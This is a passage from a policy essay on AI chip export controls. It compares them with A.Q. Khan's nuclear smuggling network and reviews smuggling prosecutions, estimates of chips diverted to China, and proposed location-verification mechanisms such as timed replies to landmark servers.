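R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks governments rely too heavily on export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries, interviews with their directors, and once-secret American and British studies. The design has stayed the same while ordinary machine tools have improved, so building one no longer requires the best workshops in the world.

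A bomb-scale enrichment plant can also be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage in which Kemp describes one that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build for perhaps $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, which would make it very hard to find. Kemp would rather address the reasons governments want bombs, by reducing threats to their security and making the weapons a source of shame.

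The evidence from Khan's customers is awkward for both sides. Libya paid heavily for his network's centrifuges, which is odd if almost any state can build its own. Kemp argues that the remaining barrier is the ability to organise and run a research programme, and in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* he names Libya as a state that this barrier stopped. He also concedes there that technical obstacles can make such internal weaknesses worse, which matters a great deal for a policy aimed at pariah states, since several of them are badly run. Albright and Hinderstein go further, arguing that both Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without the network.

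Even an export control that cannot stop a determined government may help expose it. *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016) explains that under the Additional Protocol, exporting states report sales of nuclear technology to the IAEA, which can then check whether the buyer's government declared the import. If an exporter sells without a licence, the IAEA does not get this information. The reporting covers only listed goods, and SCOPE's aluminium was not listed. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should adopt "catch-all" rules, which let a government block any item it suspects is meant for a weapon.

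Export controls probably also made Khan's network easier to infiltrate, a benefit that licensing records would not show. Because he could not buy centrifuges openly, Khan had to spread his purchases over many countries and rely on dozens of people, including the Tinners, and each additional supplier was another person an intelligence agency could recruit.

The evidence therefore supports Kemp's view that controls only delay capable states, but it does not show that the delay is worthless. Libya had no enriched uranium when its programme ended, nineteen years after Khan's first offer.

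### Lessons for chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is easier to control than the supply of centrifuges in one important respect. Khan could divide a centrifuge into a hundred parts and order them from workshops that did not know what they were making. No workshop with 30 employees can make an advanced AI chip or any useful part of one, so a smuggler has to obtain finished chips.

Libya never received the rotors for its P-2 centrifuges. Rotors have to survive extreme speeds, and SCOPE had no idea how to make them. Without them, tens of thousands of easier parts were useless. It isn't clear that export controls caused the shortage, but the case supports putting the most effort into controlling whatever is hardest to make, which for AI means advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

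Khan's other methods would work for chips with little change. A customs officer can recognise an AI chip far more easily than a centrifuge casing, but cannot tell from the chip who will use it. Export controls are therefore weakest against false end users and transit hubs, which a licence granted at the first sale will not expose. Besides the site visits that the 2025 paper proposes, officials would need informants among the traders and laws with penalties that outweigh the profits. Interdiction that only removed one shipment would achieve less than it did against Libya, because a chip smuggler can order replacements.

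### Lessons for weights

Khan took his first secrets from a subcontractor, which suggests that an AI company has to consider everyone with access to its weights, including outside firms and their employees. If Lubbers's account is right, the CIA judged that it would learn more by following a suspected thief than by stopping him. This would be riskier with model weights, because the first stolen copy could be enough to supply every later customer.

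The Swiss case shows that a government can do little once designs have been copied. Switzerland had the computers and two of the suspects in custody but still could not find out where the designs had gone. A company that recovers a thief's laptop would have the same problem.

Stolen weights could also be more useful to the thief than Khan's designs were to his customers. Anyone who bought a bomb design still needed fissile material, but someone with stolen weights may need only a server. A lack of tacit knowledge is also less of an obstacle in some uses. Libya had to turn drawings into working machines, whereas a model that finds flaws in software does the skilled work itself. Someone making a biological weapon would still have to carry out the laboratory work. In that case a model might resemble Khan's manuals, except that it can answer questions when an experiment fails.

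All of Khan's known customers were states. He visited Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, raising suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaida, but Albright and Hinderstein report no confirmed sale. The case is strong evidence that a pariah state will pay smugglers for what it cannot make. It is much weaker evidence about terrorists, who had no use for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges but might find a file of AI model weights very useful.

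## Export controls on AI chips and the smuggling cases

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and its rules are the closest existing equivalent to the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Smugglers have tried to evade them using the same methods as Khan's suppliers, mainly false end users and transit ports. But the American government designed the rules to slow China's AI development, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

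### Which chips need a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the rules. It sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800.

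BIS controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold the A100 just exceeds. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), it also controls chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or higher. Without this test, a company could sell several small chips that were each below the 4,800 threshold but together did the work of a controlled chip. The rules also cover servers that contain controlled chips.

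Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. The rules also apply to resales, so a Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia server to China needs American permission, even though a Taiwanese factory made the chips and the server may never have been in the United States.

BIS has few people to check all this. Its budget of about $190 million in the 2025 fiscal year covered controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. As recently as 2024, it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Officers make "end-use checks", visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be, but they need the host government's cooperation. Washington has therefore pressed other governments to help. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of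 Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025).

Even when inspections happen, smugglers can deceive the inspectors. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers with advance notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Inspectors therefore have to check the hardware itself as well as the serial numbers.

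### Changes since 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the original rules after Nvidia had designed slower chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The department relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

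In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The rule would have come much closer than any other American rule to the 2025 paper's aim of knowing where every chip is. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

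Some sales to China have meanwhile become legal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to US customers, and require the Chinese recipient to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. US records show approvals to sell China more than 879,000 AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), although an approval does not always lead to a delivery.

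Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remain off limits. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would write that ban into law for at least 18 months. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026) expects the bill to pass by the end of December.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips that export controls kept them from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install large numbers of banned chips and let Chinese developers train models on them.

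The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop serving them.

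The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or transferred within those countries, because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. McGuire adds that the rule restores checks meant to stop Chinese shell companies from getting TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips for them.

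Within days of the rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres renting to Chinese companies (Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (reported by AIAIAI.FYI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis*). Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals to Chinese companies by requiring partners to find 51 per cent of their customers outside China (Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

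The rule evidently affects large customers. It also put thousands of powerful chips on the second-hand market at once, and their next owners may be harder to identify than the data centres that first ordered them.

### How the chips got out

American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four cases since November 2025, over chips and servers worth about $974 million. Dennis (2026) uses Justice Department documents to trace a similar route in each case in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a false buyer or product, and the goods are shipped to China through a port or broker in Southeast Asia.

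In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu used a company called Hao Global to buy H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and ship them abroad labelled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The local US attorney described the company as having "virtually no assets or resources". Prosecutors value the chips he exported or tried to export at $160 million. Hsu pleaded guilty, and the plea agreement indicates that about 1,776 H100s reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

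In a smaller scheme in Tampa, Florida, a purported real estate company called Janford Realtor used fake contracts to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that three men, including a company executive, sold $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them to China through brokers. They also allege that the firm had nowhere to put the quantities it ordered. The indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Because most of the servers allegedly went there, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted. Courts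 had yet to test most of the allegations in these cases when Epoch AI published its study in April 2026.

The most recent charges, from October 2026, involve Earthmade Computer, a California reseller. Prosecutors value the servers it allegedly sent to China through Kuala Lumpur at $300 million, which is more than BIS's 2025 budget.

AI chip smugglers face up to 20 years in prison for each violation of the main US export law, a heavier penalty than most of A.Q. Khan's associates received for nuclear smuggling. But prosecutors can reach participants in the United States far more easily than brokers in Asia, and selling the chips is legal once they are inside China.

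### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have relied more on its ownership papers than on false labels. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, McGuire recounts, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang to a newly created company in Singapore. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and borrowed billions of dollars. Because it was Singaporean on paper, it bought chips without a licence.

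Between 2023 and late 2025, Megaspeed imported hardware worth $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in transit or at sites nobody checked, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) describes a network of owners behind the company that may have ties to China. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a data centre in China had installed a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's most powerful equipment.

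The government moved slowly. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police, the Justice Department took over the case, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. But Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suspects that some came from Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that the US government has blacklisted. Aivres can buy AI chips freely because the export rules do not forbid sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

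On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the affair. He testified that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some of Nvidia's chips to China, but had not known Megaspeed was diverting any. He also said he could not answer for companies that bought chips from his customers. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a number. In its public statement on the case, the Justice Department alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia, but McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

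For a policy of tracking chips, the most important missing fact is how many the largest importer in Southeast Asia received. Two years after the Commerce Department opened its inquiry, neither Nvidia nor the government had publicly disclosed that number or said where all the chips were.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research institute, has published the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It counts them in H100-equivalents, so one newer, faster chip counts as several. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

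The institute reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled them up for undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on the share of diverted chips that investigators have found. If they have found 80 per cent, the true total is only a quarter higher than the known one, but if they have found 10 per cent, it is ten times the known one. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible and uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

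The other calculation is based on China's grey market. It multiplies the number of sellers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid these sellers. The result is about 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
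| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share inputs. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected its figure from that of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from the same source. CNAS (2025) examined 132 online listings for controlled chips in China. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

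Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But smuggling would produce a gap like this one, of more than $3 billion, if smugglers hid the servers from Malaysian customs and had no reason to hide them from China's.

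SemiAnalysis believes, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips.

Even the low estimates of smuggling are far above 1,000 missing chips in a million, a loss small enough that secret frontier training could still be ruled out. The controls have not stopped the smuggling, but they have forced Chinese developers to pay inflated prices, rent chips abroad and wait.

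### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The same rules apply to the pariah states. The arms-embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But almost all the investigations and estimates concern China, and there is little evidence on other destinations.

The evidence of smuggling is strongest for Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, identifies several Chinese companies that advertise restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on Telegram. On 12 October, one of them, Foshan Runli Technology, offered 80 servers with eight B300 chips each, or 640 chips in total. It said that the servers were in Malaysia and would travel to Hong Kong and then "directly to Russia or any other country by agreement". According to trade data,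 the company has sent semiconductors and servers to Russia within the past three years, though the advertisements do not prove that the chips on offer were delivered. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, May 2026) also reports smuggling to Russia.

Russia doesn't fit the 2025 paper's definition of a rogue actor well, because it is a large nuclear power. WireScreen finds that Russia isn't developing frontier models and mainly uses advanced chips in its arms industry. The Russian chip trade matters here mostly because another embargoed buyer could use the same sellers and route.

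The evidence on Iran comes from one Shenzhen vendor, who told a reporter that Iranians and Russians buy Nvidia chips from him. None of the prosecutions or estimates described above documents a shipment of advanced AI chips to North Korea or to a terrorist group.

That absence is hard to interpret. Prosecutors and journalists have looked mostly for shipments to China, and they find large schemes more easily than small ones. The smallest of the four American prosecutions involved at least 400 chips. Epoch AI's list includes a student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60, but those accounts came from journalists. If North Korea had bought 30 chips through a front company in China, nothing in these sources suggests that anyone would have noticed. North Korea may also not have tried very hard, since its hackers can do a lot with models that other people run.

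### A buyer who needs a few dozen chips

A pariah state could run several copies of a large open-weight model on 32 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, measured in H100-equivalents, is about 20,000 times that number. Even if controls cut smuggling by 99 per cent, about 200 times as many chips as this buyer needs would still get through.

Price is a bigger obstacle than detection. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that a server with B300 chips sells there for up to $3.4 million, five or six times the American price. Four servers, with 32 chips in total, would cost up to $13.6 million. North Korea could pay that with stolen cryptocurrency, but most terrorist groups could not afford it.

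A terrorist cell would have no reason to buy in Shenzhen, because the licence rules depend on the destination and the buyer's nationality, and a front company in much of Europe can order a few controlled chips without a licence. It can also buy used A100s, or rent four H100s from a cloud provider for perhaps $9,000 a month, at about $3 an hour for each chip. The remote-access rule would not apply, because the company is not based in an embargoed country and four chips are far below the threshold of 760. Other laws make it a crime to knowingly supply a terrorist group, but they apply only if the provider knows who the customer is.

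Some controlled hardware is also an ordinary consumer product. The GeForce RTX 4090, one of the restricted goods in WireScreen's study, is a graphics card for video games that shops in most countries sell to anyone. Its 24 gigabytes of memory are enough to run the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

The controls are more effective against a pariah state that wants to train its own models. A cluster of 1,000 B300s takes 125 servers, which would cost about $425 million at the Shenzhen price and roughly $75 million in the United States. The buyer would also need many sellers, any of whom might inform on it, as the Tinners did on Khan. Chip controls therefore still have some effect on North Korea despite smuggling on the present scale, but only on large projects.

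### Would China help?

A small buyer in Pyongyang or Tehran would probably get chips from China, so Chinese cooperation matters more to the 2025 proposal than anything BIS can do alone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States treats advanced chips like fissile material, China may do the same.

China currently has strong reasons to refuse a shared register. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, about a third of China's AI compute arrived in breach of American law, so the register would give American prosecutors evidence. Some of the owners are universities with close ties to China's armed forces. Beijing condemned the November rule as "economic coercion", and it has not made the trade in these chips illegal at home. Its record with Russia is also discouraging, since by one estimate that WireScreen cites, China provides 88 per cent of Russia's advanced chips by value.

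The 2025 paper does not clearly separate the two aims either. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. The example closely matches what happened later, but it does not involve terrorists or small pariah states. Chinese officials who read it could reasonably conclude that chip tracking is a way to enforce controls against China.

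China could still act without telling Washington anything. It could forbid re-exports to North Korea and armed groups and make sellers in Shenzhen record their customers, while leaving its own companies' chips alone. This would serve China's interest in keeping dangerous AI away from people it cannot control, and it would require far less of China than a shared register. But other governments would have to trust that the rules were working.

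Legal sales might be a better starting point for an agreement. A Chinese company that receives H200s under the January 2026 policy has to screen its remote users, so it already accepts an American condition on who may use its chips. An agreement could allow more sales in return for reports on where the chips are. This would divide American opinion, since many supporters of export controls want fewer sales to China for reasons unrelated to terrorism. The buyers of smuggled chips would also have little reason to join.

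### Current practice and the paper's wish list

The 2025 paper asks for a licence system that records every transfer of a high-end chip, more inspections, tamper-evident cameras in data centres and verified disposal of old chips. American practice has moved towards such a licence system. Since November 2026, sellers in the five added countries have needed a licence even for a transfer within the country. The reporting exemption for American buyers resembles the one the paper proposes for companies with good records. But sales within the United States and much of Europe still leave no comparable record, and the Aivres case shows that this gap can be large inside the United States.

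Inspections fall far short of what the paper calls for. The fullest known count of Megaspeed's chips came from Nvidia, which had sold many of them. Companies can do some of this work and know their products better than BIS does, but they have a financial incentive not to question sales. To count chips regularly across Southeast Asia, a government would need many more officers, agreements with the host countries, and unannounced visits, because smugglers have exploited advance notice. Chips that report their own location could help, but someone would still have to check for false reports.

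Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule includes neither cameras nor disposal. Cameras would have made it much harder to empty a data centre unnoticed. They suit large sites, where a few can cover thousands of chips, but would be hard to justify in an office with one server.

Disposal of old chips receives the least attention, but it may matter most for small buyers. Data centres replace their chips every few years, usually while the old ones still work. As companies move to Blackwell and its successors, they will have very large numbers of H100s to sell. The paper proposes that officials confirm the destruction of any chip declared obsolete or inoperable, much as they do with chemical weapons. Its licence system would also have to track working chips through every resale, even of a single server. Owners would resist, because used chips are valuable and universities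 and small companies depend on them.

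## Chips that report their location

Hendrycks and colleagues want each AI chip to prove its identity and location, so that copied serial numbers would no longer fool inspectors. They also want chips to stop working if they are in the wrong place. Engineers have demonstrated a location check, but a chip that disables itself abroad is still a proposal.

### Timing a reply

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It is less precise than GPS but much harder to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A check has four steps:

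1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The server works out how long the exchange took.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

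distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip 3 milliseconds after sending a query, the signal can have covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the speed of light would take 30 milliseconds.

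The owner of a smuggled chip can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. Leaving a computer in Singapore to answer for the chip does not help, because that computer lacks the key and would have to forward each number to Beijing. The owner also cannot prepare answers in advance, since the numbers are random. The method relies on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer near the server and impersonate the chip.

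Chips that haven't been tampered with can also seem farther away than they are, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometres. To narrow this range, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, and regulators can put servers near large data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several servers to estimate a chip's position. If the software treats each delay as a true distance, someone can shift the estimate by adding delay. It is safer to use each delay to set a maximum distance, draw a circle of that radius around each server, and look for the chip in the area where all the circles overlap.

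Hendrycks and colleagues expect a precision of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider enough to identify the country. That is usually enough, but Pyongyang is only about 200 kilometres from Seoul, so a 3-millisecond reply to a server in Seoul would not by itself rule out North Korea. In practice, a reply from North Korea would take much longer because the country's internet traffic leaves through China or Russia.

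### How close the method is to use

Many recent chips already contain the secret key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers add the timing check by updating the firmware, the software closest to the hardware. BIS could then periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

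A demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how well the check would resist a hostile one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of timing checks as high but expects them to take two to four years. It also warns that the H100 is probably not secure enough against firmware rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an older version that lacks the check or has a known flaw. Timing checks on H100s could therefore catch careless smugglers, but might need new chips to withstand a skilled government laboratory.

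The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It recommends timing checks over video inspections and inventory software, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. CSET thinks such a system would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the debate has paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

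### Licences, networking limits and tamper detection

The 2025 paper proposes several features that go beyond reporting a location.

| Feature | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and firmware checks | Confirm which chip is replying and that its firmware is genuine | In use on recent Nvidia data-centre chips |
| Timed location checks | Limit how far away a chip can be | Demonstrated on H100s |
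| Geofencing | Disable or slow a chip outside its permitted area | Proposed |
| Expiring licences | Stop a chip whose permit has run out | Proposed |
| Networking limits | Keep smuggled chips from forming a large cluster | Proposed |
| Tamper detection | Disable a chip or raise an alarm if someone opens or moves it | Seals and motion sensors exist, but the automatic response is a proposal |

Under an expiring licence, a chip works only while it holds a current permit signed by its supplier. If permits last 90 days, a smuggled chip stops working within that time unless its new owner can renew the permit. The chip needs a clock or counter that the owner cannot turn back. Unlike a location check, a licence affects even a chip that never connects to the internet. However, honest owners who keep their chips offline would have to bring in each new permit by hand.

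Networking limits would let a chip connect only to others on an approved list, so a smuggler who collected a thousand chips from different sellers could not easily train a model on them. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a mode in which a chip can run finished models but needs permission to train new ones. This may be hard to enforce because both tasks use largely the same arithmetic.

The paper suggests detecting tampering with seals and accelerometers, which would register when someone opens a chip or moves it for a long time. Chips also move for legitimate reasons, such as delivery or a data centre's relocation, so manufacturers would need a way to authorise those moves.

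Researchers are working on hardware that could enforce such rules. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a security chip that checks location through the 5G mobile network and can itself act against a chip in the wrong place. Current schemes only report location and leave the response to exporters, regulators or inspectors.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service. According to Nvidia, a small program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. The tool can also verify a chip's firmware cryptographically, but only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, according to daily.dev. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays to estimate where chips are.

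On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as Megaspeed alone had imported. The announced requirement does not cover American cloud companies, or universities and businesses that run their own chips.

The program runs on the customer's server, so the customer can remove it. Nvidia would then notice that the data had stopped but would not know where the chips had gone. Customers still have a commercial reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with business in Malaysia, said that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

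### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want to require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced a House version. The Senate bill originally required built-in location checks within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The bill left tamper prevention to a government study, after which the Commerce Department could require further features.

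Later drafts are less strict about location checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed location checks as one acceptable method, alongside periodic audits and, for American companies that keep control of their chips, periodic certificates. NBC News reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, so the department could satisfy the law with audits alone. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance.

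The requirement applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. Chips bought inside the United States and smuggled out might therefore lack the mechanism, unless manufacturers put it in every chip they make.

In July 2026 the bill's supporters arranged to add it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

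In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, at least for a basic check.

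### Back doors and remote shutdown

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. It then published a statement opposing back doors, kill switches and spyware, arguing that any built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers a target.

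*The Chip Security Act*, a page published by the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so manufacturers could still add them voluntarily. Although Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the clause means that the bill doesn't require two measures the 2025 paper proposed, geofencing and licences that disable a chip when they expire. Foster had also wanted more at first, telling Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

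Nvidia's objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. A landmark server only needs a signed number from the chip, so a well-designed check gives it no access to the customer's data and no control over the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location features could still introduce new vulnerabilities, which is true of any added code. But if chips need expiring licences to keep running, anyone who stole the supplier's signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down legitimate data centres.

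A simple timing check seems to intrude little on privacy, since it reveals a rough area and the exporter should already know the building. A tool that also collects data on how customers use their chips is more intrusive. An independent operator, as CSET proposes, would help, though foreign customers may not trust one certified by an American agency. Supporters expect tracking to increase exports because officials could approve more sales with less fear of diversion, as *The Chip Security Act* argues. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology.

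Mutual sabotage makes China even less likely to consent to remote shutdown. If American companies could switch off chips in Chinese data centres, Washington would have an easy way to disable a Chinese AI project. Location checks are easier for China to accept, and it could run its own landmark servers to look for chips that had left the country, without sharing the results with Washington.

### What the checks would do against a pariah state

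AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those chips had been required to respond to a server in India every month, the company could not have pretended they were still there, and BIS could have sent its few inspectors to that company first.

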